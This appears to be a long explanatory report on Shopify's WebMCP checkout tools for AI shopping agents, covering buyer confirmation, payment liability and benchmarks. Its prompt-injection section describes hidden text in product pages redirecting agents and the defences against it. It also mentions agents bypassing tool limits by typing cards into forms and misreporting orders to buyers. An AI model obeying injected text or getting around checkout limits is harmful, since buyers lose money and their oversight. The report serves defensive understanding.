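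### Placing the order and reading the receipt

Once the checkout has the address, delivery option and card, its status should be `ready_for_complete`. The agent shows the buyer the sweater and the $86.10 total, gets their permission and calls `complete_checkout`. The call doesn't include a card number or login token because the open checkout already has a payment method and the buyer's session.

Shopify's systems look up the card linked to the identifier and send the charge for approval. This is the only step in the purchase that uses the card number, and it involves Shopify, the payment processor and the buyer's bank, but not the agent's software. If the bank issues a 3-D Secure challenge, the buyer answers it in the same tab before the agent continues.

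A successful order takes the buyer to the "Thank you" page. There, the agent can call `get_checkout`, which at this stage returns the receipt, and tell the buyer that the order went through and how much it cost. The card number stays in the wallet for the next purchase.

The move to the "Thank you" page creates a small risk of ordering twice. If the page changes before `complete_checkout` returns its result, the agent receives `null` and might mistake this for a failure and buy a second sweater. The agent can avoid this by first checking the page for a receipt, which proves that the order exists.

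Agents on servers must send a unique code, called an idempotency key, with each request to place an order, so that they can repeat the request without placing a second order if the connection fails. The browser tools do not accept the part of the request that contains this key. Shopify may prevent duplicate orders in other ways, but a browser agent should still check for a receipt before trying again.

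### How much of the card the agent sees

As far as Shopify's documentation shows, the tools give the agent at most a label for the card and its last few digits.

The most important rule is the general one in the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), described earlier, that a saved card appears without its number. The UCP specification states that such an entry has "no raw credential" and gives a Shop Pay entry as an example of the format.

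Shopify also publishes a sample of a card as it appears in the checkout object. The sample contains an identifier, the name of the payment service, the type "card", the brand Visa and the digits 4242. It is less direct evidence because it shows Google Pay in a checkout embedded in another app. But both checkouts use the UCP format, so a card from Shop Pay should look much the same.

The update rules in Checkout MCP are the third piece of evidence. The merchant sends the display details to the agent, which must remove them before sending the object back. The agent selects a card by its identifier and cannot edit the brand or the digits.

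These limits apply to what the tools return, but many browser agents can also see the page. For a saved card, the page normally shows the same label and last digits. When a buyer types in a new card, though, an agent that takes screenshots could capture the full number, unless its developer has made it stop viewing the page at that point, as OpenAI said it did with Operator.

Shop Pay keeps the card number from the company that runs the agent, but that company may still receive the rest of the order. The checkout object can contain the buyer's name, email address, phone number and home address, along with everything they are buying.

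### Changing the items

The agent cannot add, remove or change items once it reaches the checkout. `update_checkout` uses the same object as Checkout MCP, but Shopify specifies that it ignores the list of items. It also ignores attribution, the information about which link or advertisement led to the sale.

The tool ignores the items rather than rejecting them, so an agent could request two sweaters, receive a normal response and continue as if the change had worked. It would detect the failure only by checking the quantity in the returned object.

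To buy a second sweater, the agent has to call `navigate_to_storefront`, change the cart and go through `proceed_to_checkout` again. Shopify launched the cart tool in August and revised it during the autumn. In late October, an agent could still use `update_cart` to add or remove individual items. By late November, it had to send the complete list of what the cart should contain, and the tool removed everything else, so an agent that sent only the new item would remove the rest of the cart.

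In the newer version, the tool also leaves the cart unchanged and returns its current contents if the shopper has edited it since the agent last read it. A shopper can therefore add a pair of socks while the agent is working without losing them at the next update.

### New cards and guest checkout

The tools cannot enter a new card. According to McSaveney, an agent can use a card the buyer has already saved in Shop Pay, or it can fill in a billing address for a guest, who then has to choose the payment method. The guest might type in a card number or pick another payment service the store accepts.

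If the buyer doesn't have Shop Pay, the agent can still enter the address, apply the discount code and select the delivery option. The buyer then sees a checkout with a total of $86.10 and only has to pay. This is similar to the prepared checkout links that agents used before September. The main improvement is that the agent can keep changing the delivery option or discount code while the buyer has the checkout open.

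The same applies at stores that do not offer Shop Pay, including Shopify merchants that use another payment provider instead of Shopify Payments. Shopify Payments is not available in every country, so whether the agent can finish a purchase depends partly on where the merchant is based. Shopify Payments is available in New Zealand, where McSaveney concludes that the new tools cover most stores on the current checkout.

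An agent that can control the whole browser might try to get around the limit by typing a card number into the card form. Shopify tells developers not to bypass a tool by operating the page's controls directly. Because the tools don't accept new cards, the agent is less useful to a thief with stolen card numbers, although Shopify has not given this as its reason for the limit.

### Checkouts without tools

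Some checkouts offer an agent no tools at all, and the buyer has to complete them on the page. Shopify lists these groups:

- Business-to-business checkouts, where companies buy from wholesalers, often at negotiated prices or on credit.
- Embedded checkouts, which appear inside another company's app or website, and checkouts built with Shopify's software kits for mobile apps.
- Checkouts that contain goods from another shop.
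- Draft orders, which a merchant prepares for a customer, along with changes to existing orders and requests for outstanding payments.

Embedded checkouts connect to agents through their own system, the Embedded Checkout Protocol, which lets the app that displays the checkout take over tasks such as changing the address or choosing the payment method. WebMCP tools would give the agent a second way to control the same page. Shopify does not explain the other exclusions, but most involve terms that the merchant and customer settled outside the normal cart.

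The new tools are not available in mobile software kits, including Checkout Kit, which Shopify recommended to developers of buying agents in 2025. To use the tools, an agent has to work in a browser that supports WebMCP.

Even in an eligible checkout, the tools cannot operate any apps the merchant has added, for example to offer gift wrapping or ask the buyer to confirm their age. If an app requires an answer before the order can go ahead, the buyer has to give it, and the agent then reads the checkout again.

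### Three-page checkouts

Shopify's current checkout layout has one page, while the older one has three, typically for contact details, delivery and payment. In mid-October, McSaveney reported that the tools did not appear on three-page checkouts unless the shopper used Shop Pay. The tools were therefore unavailable at these stores to guests and to Shop Pay customers who had not yet chosen to use it.

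By late November, Shopify had expanded its documentation to include `navigate_checkout`, which moves an eligible three-page checkout to the next step or back to an earlier one. The original three tools could not do this. On a one-page checkout, an agent can reach the address, delivery option and payment method without changing pages, but on the older layout it has to finish one page before it can work on the next.

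An agent on a three-page checkout has more to keep track of. It might enter the address on the first page, select the $6.00 delivery option on the second and reach the payment on the third. If the buyer then changes the address, the agent may have to go back and choose the delivery option again, because the old price may no longer apply.

The November documentation still limits the tools to eligible checkouts. Some three-page checkouts are not eligible, including those in the excluded groups. Developers cannot tell from a store's layout whether the tools will be available, so their agents need to check the tool list on each checkout.

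### Why Shopify recommends Checkout MCP

Shopify recommends that developers use Checkout MCP unless their agent is already working in the buyer's browser. An agent on a server controls its own checkout session and can create, change and complete a purchase from anywhere, without relying on that browser.

With the server version, the agent can also change the items during checkout and cancel the session, neither of which the browser tools allow. This is a considerable advantage for a service that assembles orders from a conversation. If the buyer asks for a second sweater at the last moment, the agent can update the checkout without going back to the shop.

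Developers may also have a financial reason to prefer a server agent, which can record where a sale came from. Shopify pays commission on some products that agents find through its catalogue. To earn it, the agent must include the product's catalogue identifier exactly as Shopify supplied it. The browser version of `update_checkout` ignores attribution, so an agent cannot use it to record the referral at checkout. Shopify does not mention this in its recommendation.

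Checkout MCP takes more work to set up. An agent that authenticates with an access token needs a new one after 60 minutes. Shopify also limits checkout requests more strictly than cart requests, and advises developers to finalize the items in a cart before creating a checkout.

The recommended route does not always let the agent finish the purchase either. Shopify's standard sequence for Checkout MCP ends with a payment link for the buyer. An eligible agent can place the order itself, but to charge a Shop Pay wallet it needs a Shop Token, Shop Pay's substitute for the card number.

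A browser agent avoids that extra step because the buyer has already logged in to Shop Pay on the page. If a shopper is using Gemini in Chrome to look at a sweater, moving the purchase to a server would require creating a second checkout and connecting the wallet again. Checkout WebMCP lets the agent continue with the shopper's existing cart and saved card.

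## What the buyer confirms before the order is placed

Once the buyer has logged in to Shop Pay and chosen a saved card, a browser agent can complete the purchase with one call to `complete_checkout`. Shopify requires the agent to let the buyer see "the current order and total" and get their permission before it places the order, according to developer documentation quoted by McSaveney.

The buyer has to see the final order before the agent places it. A request such as "buy me a cotton sweater" isn't enough, because there is no order to show yet. Approving the cart isn't enough either if the checkout later adds delivery and tax.

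### Who enforces the rule

As far as Shopify's documentation shows, the agent's developer is responsible for getting the buyer's confirmation. Shopify describes `complete_checkout` as a tool that places the order after the buyer confirms it, which tells developers when to call it. Its guides do not describe how the checkout page would verify that the buyer had agreed.

The page, the buyer's session and the state of the checkout determine what each tool can do. All three can be in order even if nobody has asked the buyer to confirm the order. If a developer left out that question, or the model behind the agent skipped it, the order might well go through. The documents give no sign that the page enforces confirmation, though Shopify may run checks that it has not published.

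Shopify could act against a careless developer afterwards. It can use Web Bot Auth signatures to identify who operates the software, and it already varies server agents' access based on how they identify themselves. However, Shopify does not describe any penalty for an agent that orders without permission.

The browser could also ask the buyer to confirm first if `complete_checkout` carried WebMCP's `consequentialHint`, but Shopify does not specify in its guides whether it includes this hint.

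In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025), Nathan Parker of Google's Chrome security team wrote that Chrome's agent would ask for permission before completing a purchase or payment, or leave that step to the user. This is a stronger safeguard than an instruction to the model, because the browser's ordinary code can block the action. But the check is for Google's agent, and another company's agent in the same browser may have no equivalent. Parker's account also predates the WebMCP preview, so it doesn't establish whether a call to `complete_checkout` triggers the same permission request as a click on "Pay now".

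Universal Commerce Protocol's general requirement that users finalise the checkout themselves is stricter than Shopify's rule. The protocol specifies a "trusted and deterministic UI" for this step. "Deterministic" means that ordinary software always displays the same data in the same way, unlike a summary written by a language model.

Shopify's browser version meets that requirement only in part. The checkout page is a trusted interface open in the buyer's tab, but the agent places the order. Yoav Weiss of Shopify says that in co-browsing, the buyer confirms the order. But if the agent works in the background or in a cloud browser, the buyer could approve a purchase in a chat window without seeing the checkout page.

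### Login, permission and the bank's challenge

Only one of the buyer's actions during a purchase gives the agent permission to place the order, though several may feel like approval.

| What the buyer does | What it establishes | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Logs in to Shop Pay | This person has access to the wallet | Shopify |
| Permits the order | The buyer wants these goods at this total | The agent's developer |
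| Passes a 3-D Secure challenge | The person paying is the cardholder | The issuing bank |

*When AI Helps You Shop, How Do You Confirm an Order* (Yokota, 2026) similarly distinguishes the buyer's consent from the placing of the order. At an ordinary checkout, a person does both with a single click.

The buyer always completes the Shop Pay login. Logging in opens the wallet, but a buyer might do this only to see which addresses are on file. An agent that treated the login as consent to the order would break Shopify's rule.

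A 3-D Secure challenge also goes to the buyer, but many payments never trigger one. UCP's *Payment Authentication Extension* provides for a step, invisible to the buyer, that collects data about the device, and this data may be enough to satisfy the bank. The agent may then be the only one to ask whether the buyer wants the item.

In the European Union, a bank's authentication challenge comes close to an independent check on the total. Under the EU's rules on strong customer authentication (Delegated Regulation 2018/389), the bank must tell the payer the amount and the payee, and the resulting code is valid only for that amount and payee. The same regulation lets banks skip the check for many payments, including some online payments of up to €30 and larger ones that the payment provider assesses as low-risk. The United States has no general requirement of this kind for online card payments.

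Shopify also lists a "review step" among the things the buyer has to do on the page. This is a form of escalation, and the page does enforce it, because the status stays at `requires_escalation` until the buyer acts. The step applies to checkouts that call for a review, so it doesn't show that every order gets one.

The buyer also completes any steps that the merchant's checkout apps add, such as an age check. These apps can change the price, which can make an earlier permission out of date. If the buyer adds gift wrapping for $4, any permission they gave earlier was for a cheaper order.

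Optional steps are easier to miss. If the tools do not cover gift wrapping, an agent that works only through them has no reason to mention it, and the buyer may find out about it only by looking at the page.

### When the total changes after the buyer has agreed

Take the sweater from the earlier example. The agent shows the buyer an order for $86.10, which includes $6.00 for delivery, and the buyer agrees. Before the agent places the order, the buyer asks whether the sweater could arrive sooner. The agent finds a $15.00 option and selects it:

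$89.00 − $8.90 + $15.00 = $95.10

The buyer gave permission for an order at $86.10, but the total is now $95.10, so Shopify's rule requires the agent to ask again. The agent must show the buyer the order with the faster delivery and the new total, and get permission before it calls `complete_checkout`.

It makes little difference that the buyer asked about faster delivery, because they may have expected to pay $2 more and might rather wait once they learn it costs $9. An instruction such as "use the fastest option, whatever it costs" would not satisfy the wording of the rule either, because the buyer has not seen the total, though an agent could argue that it already had permission. A ceiling such as "anything under $100" falls short for the same reason. Shopify handles that sort of advance permission separately, through spending budgets for agents outside the buyer's browser.

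The rule is less clear when the total falls. Read literally, it would require the agent to ask the buyer again, but few buyers would object if a late discount lowered the price to $81.10 and the agent went ahead. A careful developer would probably have the agent ask whenever anything in the order changes, since a lower price can result from a mistake, such as a missing item.

Shopify's guides do not describe any check that the total the buyer approved matches the total the page is about to charge, so the agent has to make that check. The safest sequence is to call `get_checkout`, show the buyer the result, wait for approval, then call `get_checkout` again and place the order only if nothing has changed. The second call matters because the buyer can edit the page while the agent waits. The storefront's cart tool rejects an update if the shopper has changed the cart since the agent last read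 it, but Shopify does not describe a similar safeguard for `complete_checkout`.

The confirmation should also include the delivery address. Shopify's rule mentions only the order and the total, and an order with the right item and price can still be sent to an old address.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives both its user's request and the contents of a web page as text. In prompt injection, someone exploits this by putting text on a page that reads like an instruction, and the agent follows it as if it came from the user. In a shop, the text could be in a product description or a customer review, and the merchant may not have written or noticed it.

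Shopify advises treating text from merchants and third parties as data rather than instructions, which addresses the danger that such text could mislead an agent. Its rule against operating the page's controls directly also limits the damage a misled agent can do, because an agent can do less with the tools than with the page's controls.

The advice about text is sound, but developers can't reliably follow it. They can label outside text as untrusted and train the model to disregard commands in it, but a cleverly worded passage may still get through. Google therefore added defences around the model in Chrome. Parker describes a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks each action the agent proposes against the user's goal and can veto it. It receives only a description of the action, so text on the page cannot reach it directly. Chrome also limits which sites the agent can read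 from and act on during a task, and runs a classifier to detect injection attempts. WebMCP's `untrustedContentHint` fits the same approach.

Prompt injection is the best argument for enforcing the permission rule outside the agent. If an attacker has misled the agent, its order summary may also be wrong, and the buyer could approve one order while the checkout contains another. Buyers can catch the difference by reading the summary on Shopify's page, which comes from the checkout itself, but may miss it if they see only a confirmation in the agent's chat.

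### How often shopping agents go wrong

Researchers have mostly tested shopping agents on simulated stores, where nobody loses money. The agents failed in several ways, and a confirmation step would catch some of these failures much more easily than others.

Even without an attacker, agents in 2025 failed a large share of shopping tasks. *WebMall* (Peeters, Steiner, Schwarz and colleagues, 2025) tested agents running on GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4 in four online shops built with real product offers. The 91 tasks ranged from finding the cheapest offer for a product to completing a checkout. The best configurations completed 75% of the basic tasks and 53% of the advanced ones, which included tasks with vague requirements. The failure rates overstate how often agents would buy the wrong product, because many tasks required searching all four shops and counted as failures if the agent missed an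 offer.

An agent can also buy something that fits the request but is a poor choice. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes, Figueroa and colleagues ran randomised trials in a mock store, changing the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. The agents strongly favoured certain positions on the page, which differed between models. They were less likely to choose products labelled "sponsored" and more likely to choose those endorsed by the platform. A confirmation does little to prevent poor choices of this kind, because a buyer who is shown a sweater for $89.00 can't tell that the agent passed over a better one because of its position on the page.

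Shops can exploit such weaknesses without any hidden text. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents on dark patterns, which are page designs that steer people into choices they did not intend. It used 700 tasks, 600 of them generated and 100 taken from real websites. The designs steered agents to the unwanted outcome in more than 70% of tasks, compared with an average of 31% for people. Larger models and those that reasoned for longer were more susceptible, so better models may not solve the problem on their own. Shopify's structured tools should help, because an agent that reads a list of delivery options has less need to look at how the page presents them. An unwanted extra would also appear in the order and the total, where an attentive buyer could spot it.

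Models differ widely in how well they resist prompt injection. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which agents for customers dealt with agents for businesses, some of which tried to manipulate them. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every manipulation strategy. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, strong prompt injection redirected all payments to the manipulative businesses. The agents negotiated through messages rather than web pages, so the test is better evidence about the models than about browsers.

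Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025) describes tests of a browser agent acting on its own in 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded in 23.6% of cases without Anthropic's new defences and in 11.2% with them. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with further defences, against an attacker who adapted to the agent and had many attempts. The tests differed, so the fall from 11.2% to 1% does not cleanly measure progress, and Anthropic was assessing its own product. It still called 1% a meaningful risk. Even rare failures will occur when an agent visits thousands of pages for thousands of people.

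All of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models probably make fewer plain mistakes. The agents also acted without a person checking the result, so the figures show how many mistakes buyers might have to catch at confirmation. Buyers will only catch them if they read the confirmation, and a person who has approved 20 correct orders in a row may not look closely at the next one.

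### How Stripe and PayPal obtain approval

Stripe and PayPal have also adapted their checkouts to browser agents, and announced their work in the two weeks before Shopify's launch. PayPal published *WebMCP is here* (2026) on 16 September. *How Stripe is designing Checkout for AI agents* (Mecozzi and Kaliski, 2026) presented Stripe's use of WebMCP on 22 September.

With PayPal, the agent can search the shop, prepare the cart and start the checkout, but it can't approve the purchase. The buyer does that in PayPal's own interface, after signing in, choosing or confirming how to pay, and reviewing the transaction. For now, this is an option for merchants on PayPal's Store Sync platform.

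If the price of the sweater rose to $95.10 before the handover, the buyer would see the new figure on PayPal's screen, whether or not the agent had mentioned it. This screen interrupts the buyer on every order, but PayPal's own benchmark suggests that agents can still save time before reaching it. In a test shop, the agent bought a gift card with three tool calls instead of more than 30 steps on the page, and took about half as long. PayPal called the test small and its results directional.

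Stripe separates the checkout from the wallet. Stripe Checkout is the merchant's payment page, and Stripe's *Agentic commerce* describes the page's WebMCP support as a structured path to purchase. Approval comes from Link, the wallet. According to The Paypers' *Stripe launches Link wallet for autonomous AI agent payments*, the user first authorises the agent to use Link, and the agent can then submit a spend request.

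According to Stripe, users of Meta's Muse receive a request in the chat to approve the transaction total for every purchase. Muse then pays with the user's saved payment method at the more than one million businesses that accept Link. Elsewhere, Link issues a single-use virtual card restricted to the approved purchase.

A restricted card helps enforce the buyer's approval by limiting what the agent can do afterwards. If the restriction includes the exact amount, a $95.10 charge on a card for $86.10 would fail, and the agent would have to go back to the buyer. Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* also describes a looser option for developers, in which the user approves a budget and leaves the individual purchases to the agent.

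| | Where the buyer approves | What stands behind the approval |
|---|---|---|
| Shopify's browser tools | Wherever the agent asks | A rule for the agent's developer |
| Stripe's Link with Muse | In the chat | Link controls the payment method, or issues a card for the approved purchase |
| PayPal with Store Sync | In PayPal's interface | PayPal takes the approval itself |

PayPal's arrangement gives the buyer the strongest protection against an agent that misreports an order. Shopify's takes the least effort from the buyer, who can answer in the conversation and let the agent finish the checkout. A developer using Shop Pay could match PayPal's level of assurance by not calling `complete_checkout` and having the buyer press the button on the page instead.

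### Who bears the loss from an unintended order

If the agent chooses the wrong colour and the buyer approves the order, the usual return rules apply. In the EU, the Consumer Rights Directive gives buyers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases without giving a reason, though they may have to pay the return postage, and some goods, such as perishable or personalised items, are exempt. US federal law gives buyers no general right to return goods bought online, so they depend on the shop's policy and state law.

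An order the buyer never approved is harder to resolve. In both jurisdictions, the outcome depends on whether the payment was unauthorised, and legislators wrote the definitions of that term with people in mind.

For credit cards in the United States, the Truth in Lending Act limits the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use is unauthorised if someone other than the cardholder uses the card without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder gets no benefit from it. Apparent authority exists where the cardholder's conduct gives others good reason to believe that someone is acting for them. A buyer who logs in to Shop Pay and sets an agent to work in that tab has arguably created that impression. The bank could also argue that the buyer benefited by receiving the goods.

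Debit cards come under Regulation E, which limits the consumer's liability to $50 or $500, depending on how quickly they report the problem, but can leave them with later losses if they wait too long. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary covers a closely parallel case, in which a consumer gives a card to a family member or co-worker who then spends more than the consumer allowed. The consumer is fully liable until they tell the bank that the person no longer has permission. Under the same rule, the buyer in the example, who had agreed to $86.10, would have to bear the $95.10 charge.

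The comparison may not hold. An AI agent is not a person under Regulation E, although the company that runs it is. The buyer also never gave the agent a card or a code, and only let it work in a session where the wallet was open. A bank could argue that this gave the agent a means of access to the account, and the buyer could answer that they had only permitted it to prepare an order. If injected text misled the agent, the buyer could also point out that Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised when a thief obtained the means of access through fraud, but the attacker in this case may never have obtained it.

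Under the federal E-SIGN Act, a contract with the shop does not lose its validity just because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person the contract would bind. The Act does not specify when an agent's mistake is attributable to its user.

EU law starts out more favourable to the buyer. Under the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it. If the payer denies consenting, the bank must show that it authenticated the payment correctly, and a record of the card's use does not necessarily prove consent. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The payer is liable for at most €50, unless they acted fraudulently or were grossly negligent with their card or login details. If the bank did not require strong authentication,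 an honest payer is generally liable for nothing.

The directive lets the payer and the bank agree on how consent is given. A bank could therefore argue that the buyer consented by using the wallet as designed, and that any dispute about the agent's instructions is between the buyer and the agent's developer. A buyer who passed a 3-D Secure challenge showing the amount would have little chance of denying consent to it.

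Another EU rule could put the loss on the merchant. The Consumer Rights Directive requires traders to make sure consumers explicitly acknowledge, when ordering, that they will have to pay. If the order involves a button, the button must make this clear, and an order that breaks the rule does not bind the consumer. An agent that calls `complete_checkout` does not press a button. If the buyer gave permission in a chat, the acknowledgement happened in an interface the merchant could not see or design. Courts would have to decide whether that satisfies the directive.

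The payment rules in both places deal mainly with the payer and the bank, even though the developer is the obvious party to blame when an agent skips the question. To recover money from the developer, a buyer would have to rely on its terms of service or on general contract and consumer law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, but it covers injury and damage to property or data, not the price of an unwanted purchase.

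Private schemes protect buyers in some cases. Link, for example, includes 90 days of purchase protection on eligible transactions with some merchants, The Paypers reported. Where no such scheme applies, the best evidence would be a record of what the agent showed the buyer and how the buyer replied. With Shopify's browser tools, that record may exist only in the agent developer's systems. A merchant answering a dispute would then have to get it from a company it has no contract with.

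## What the launch test showed and what shoppers gained

Agents could already complete a Shopify checkout by simulating clicks, so the new tools had to be faster, cheaper or more reliable to be worth using. Shopify's checkout team compared the two methods, and Gil Greenberg shared the results around the time of the launch.

### The benchmark

The team made 60 attempts with each method. Shopify reports these results:

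| | Checkout tools | Browser automation |
|---|---|---|
| Time per attempt | 10.3 seconds | 27.4 seconds |
| Successful attempts | 60 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Cost | 58% lower | Basis for comparison |

The tools cut checkout time by 17 seconds, from 27.4 to 10.3, making it about 2.7 times as fast. McSaveney says the attempts took place in Shopify's own test shops and that the company was evaluating its own work, but finds the direction of the result believable.

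Shopify presents the figures without naming the AI model, describing the task or defining a successful attempt. It doesn't say whether the agents paid with Shop Pay. The tools cannot enter a new card, so if success meant a paid order, the agents using them probably had a saved Shop Pay card. If success meant a checkout ready for the buyer to pay, the test did not measure payment.

The missing details could change the size of the advantage. If the 27.4 seconds is an average that includes the four failures, and each failure ran for two minutes before the test stopped it, the 56 successful attempts would have averaged about 21 seconds. The tools would then have been twice as fast rather than 2.7 times. The two-minute limit is hypothetical, but failed attempts often take longer than successful ones. The automation method matters too, because an agent that reads screenshots may perform quite differently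 from one that reads the page's code.

Even so, such a large difference in time over 120 attempts is unlikely to be due to chance. One call to `update_checkout` can replace several rounds of looking at the page, deciding what to click and waiting for the result, so it should save a lot of time.

### The difference in reliability

The evidence that the tools are more reliable is much weaker. Four failures against none looks like a clear win, but it could easily be luck. Suppose both methods were equally reliable, and the four failures fell at random among the 120 attempts. The probability that all four would fall in the automation group is:

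(60 × 59 × 58 × 57) ÷ (120 × 119 × 118 × 117) ≈ 0.059

The usual calculation, Fisher's exact test, gives a p-value of about 0.12. This includes the chance of an equally lopsided result in the other direction, which would have been just as surprising. Researchers commonly call a difference statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05. With 60 attempts per method and no failures for the tools, browser automation would have had to fail six times to meet that threshold.

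The tools' 60 successes in 60 attempts are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from zero to almost 5%. If the tools failed 5% of the time, they would still succeed 60 times in a row in about one test out of 22 (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). The 95% confidence interval for browser automation's failure rate is about 2% to 16%, which overlaps with that range.

These calculations treat each attempt as independent. If Shopify repeated the same purchase in the same few shops, the 60 attempts contain less information than 60 different orders would.

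Test shops may also be easier for agents than real ones, because a real merchant's checkout can include apps that the tools do not cover, such as gift wrapping or age checks. An agent that simulates clicks might get through such a step, while one that follows Shopify's rules has to wait for the buyer. The tools could therefore appear less effective on live stores if a researcher counted only the orders that agents finished without help.

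The benchmark does not measure whether an agent bought what the buyer wanted. An agent can complete a checkout without error and still order the wrong sweater, so the buyer has to catch mistakes like that when confirming the purchase.

### Other tests of the same method

nekuda's larger *WindTunnel benchmark run* (2026) supports the general result. It tested ten combinations of model, software and interface on 49 tasks across eight websites, with three attempts at each task. Agents using WebMCP succeeded in 97% of attempts, compared with 84% to 94% for agents that worked from screenshots or the page's structure. They were also three to four times as fast and cost between a third and an eleventh as much.

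The design nekuda describes would produce 1,470 runs, but nekuda reports 2,352, so the headline description must leave something out. Still, the test covered more varied tasks than a checkout benchmark, and it found some failures with the tools. Shopify's 60 successes in a row are consistent with a 3% failure rate, which would produce such a streak about 16% of the time.

*Why WebMCP matters* (Weiss, 2026) cites larger figures from nekuda, which put WebMCP at up to 7.5 times as fast as other ways of operating a page and up to 47 times cheaper. Both figures describe the most favourable comparison. Shopify's own figure of 2.7 is lower and comes from a smaller test, but it concerns the task discussed here.

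PayPal's small gift-card test also found that an agent took about half as long with WebMCP. The agreement among the three companies makes the speed advantage credible, but all three had a commercial interest in the result, so an independent test on live stores would be better evidence of its size.

### What the savings mean for a shopper

Seventeen seconds matters most to a user who is watching the agent, and someone who has left it to work in the background may not notice the difference. Shopify argues that browser automation is a poor experience because the user sees the agent work through a page designed for people, often more slowly than they would themselves.

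The benchmark doesn't compare the agent with a person checking out alone. A buyer logged in to Shop Pay with the right address on file may need only a few clicks, while an agent still has to stop and ask for permission. Using the agent to order one sweater could therefore take longer. The agent is more useful when it has also found the product, compared delivery options or tried several discount codes.

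The lower cost mainly benefits the company that runs the agent. In nekuda's test, the cheapest WebMCP set-ups cost a median of about half a cent or less per task, so even a large percentage saving comes to pennies. Shoppers could benefit indirectly if their AI subscription limits how much work the agent can do, or if lower costs persuade companies to offer shopping agents for free.

Privacy is a clearer gain over some of the earlier workarounds, because the agent's company does not receive the saved card's number. With Shopify's tools, the buyer also logs in on the page and has no reason to give the agent a password. McSaveney reports that when Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse in September, one of its complaints was that the agent appeared to be storing customers' credentials.

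With a saved address, the buyer types less and doesn't have to dictate a postcode that the agent might get wrong.

The buyer can also see the agent's changes in the open tab. If the agent picks the $15.00 delivery option, the buyer can switch back to the $6.00 one. Weiss considers this the main advantage of co-browsing, because the user can take over at any point. Co-browsing improves on prepared checkout links, but only for buyers who have the tab in view.

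Buyers can also use an agent they already know instead of learning a different assistant at each store. Weiss gives the example of searching for trail running shoes with a heel drop of no more than 5 mm, a detail that many stores' search filters do not include. An agent can read the specifications and then continue to the checkout with the same cart. In that example, the search tools provide most of the value, and the checkout tools save the shopper from taking over at the end.

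### What the shopper needs

The agent can finish a purchase only if the buyer has a Shop Pay account with a saved card, the store accepts Shop Pay and the agent supports WebMCP. Regular Shop Pay users give up little. New customers have to enter their details once and let Shopify keep them, which is a drawback for anyone who prefers to check out as a guest or pay another way.

Guests still have to handle the payment themselves, so the 10.3 seconds in Shopify's test is a poor guide to how long their purchases would take.

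OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that the built-in browser keeps its state separate from the user's usual browser. Someone logged in to Shop Pay in Chrome should therefore expect to log in again when ChatGPT opens the same store. ChatGPT can wait while the user signs in, and the browser has autofill and password management to make later purchases easier.

### Compatible agents and browsers by December 2026

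In late November, agents could still call the tools only in Chromium-based browsers, according to Shopify's documentation. The Edge trial was due to expire on 17 November, so support in Edge after that date depended on Microsoft extending the trial or releasing the feature.

ChatGPT was the clearest example of a widely available agent that could use the tools. Its desktop app for macOS and Windows has a built-in browser that supports WebMCP under the name "site tools". According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT finds a page's tools automatically if the feature is available on the user's account. Users can turn the feature off in the browser's permission settings.

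Not every ChatGPT user has access to site tools. Search Engine Journal reported that they required the GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra model and did not work with GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI also excluded Enterprise and Edu workspaces. The feature did not work when ChatGPT controlled Chrome, even though Chrome supports WebMCP.

OpenAI supports WebMCP in general, and its documentation describes tools that any supported page can offer. ChatGPT should therefore find Shopify's checkout tools, but it might not use them to place an order. If a page has no suitable tool, ChatGPT may use the page in the ordinary way, according to an August report in Search Engine Journal. The shopper might not know which method ChatGPT is using.

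Google's equivalent is auto browse, which lets Gemini operate websites in Chrome. McSaveney reports that, as of mid-October, Google had announced it only for paying subscribers in the United States and India. Meta launched Muse in the United States. Muse's partnership with Shopify covers Shop Pay, but it is unclear from the announcement whether every Muse purchase uses the browser tools.

Availability was less consistent outside those countries. McSaveney found that the agents had not reached many shoppers in New Zealand. OpenAI bases access to site tools on the user's account rather than on a published list of countries, so ChatGPT may have been available to some of the shoppers the agents had not reached.

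Developers had more options. Weiss mentions that Cloudflare, a website hosting and security company, had added WebMCP support to its Kitesurf product. Chrome for Developers (2026) describes a setting that turns on WebMCP for local testing. These options let developers build and test agents, but they do not give ordinary buyers a working shopping agent.

A store's bot defences may block even a compatible agent. McSaveney cites a TechCrunch report that Walmart, which wanted orders from Muse, was blocking the agent with a button meant to verify that the visitor was human. Walmart doesn't use Shopify's checkout, but a Shopify merchant's bot defences could also block an agent before it reaches any tools.

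### How many shoppers used the tools

The available public figures do not appear to include how many orders browser agents have placed with the checkout tools or how many shoppers have tried them.

*Getting Your Product Into ChatGPT Isn't The Hard Part* (Jarboe, 2026) reports a 15-fold increase in AI shopping orders on Shopify. The checkout tools can't have contributed to this increase, because they launched more than three weeks after the article appeared on 4 September. The figure covers AI shopping more broadly, and the number of orders may have been small to begin with.

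The roughly 172 million tool registrations in the Chrome trial are even weaker evidence about shoppers. A page can register its tools even when the visitor has no agent, so people who shop without AI could add to the total. A single visit to a Shopify store can also register several tools.

The most direct account of use also predates the checkout launch. Blend Commerce, an agency that works with Shopify stores, told its newsletter readers that use of WebMCP was "low… very low", though it expected that to change. It gave no figures and sees only some stores, but its impression fits the limited availability of compatible agents at the time. ChatGPT's support and the checkout launch gave shoppers more reason to use WebMCP that autumn, but how many did is unknown.

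### Shopify's engineering account and the gaps in WebMCP

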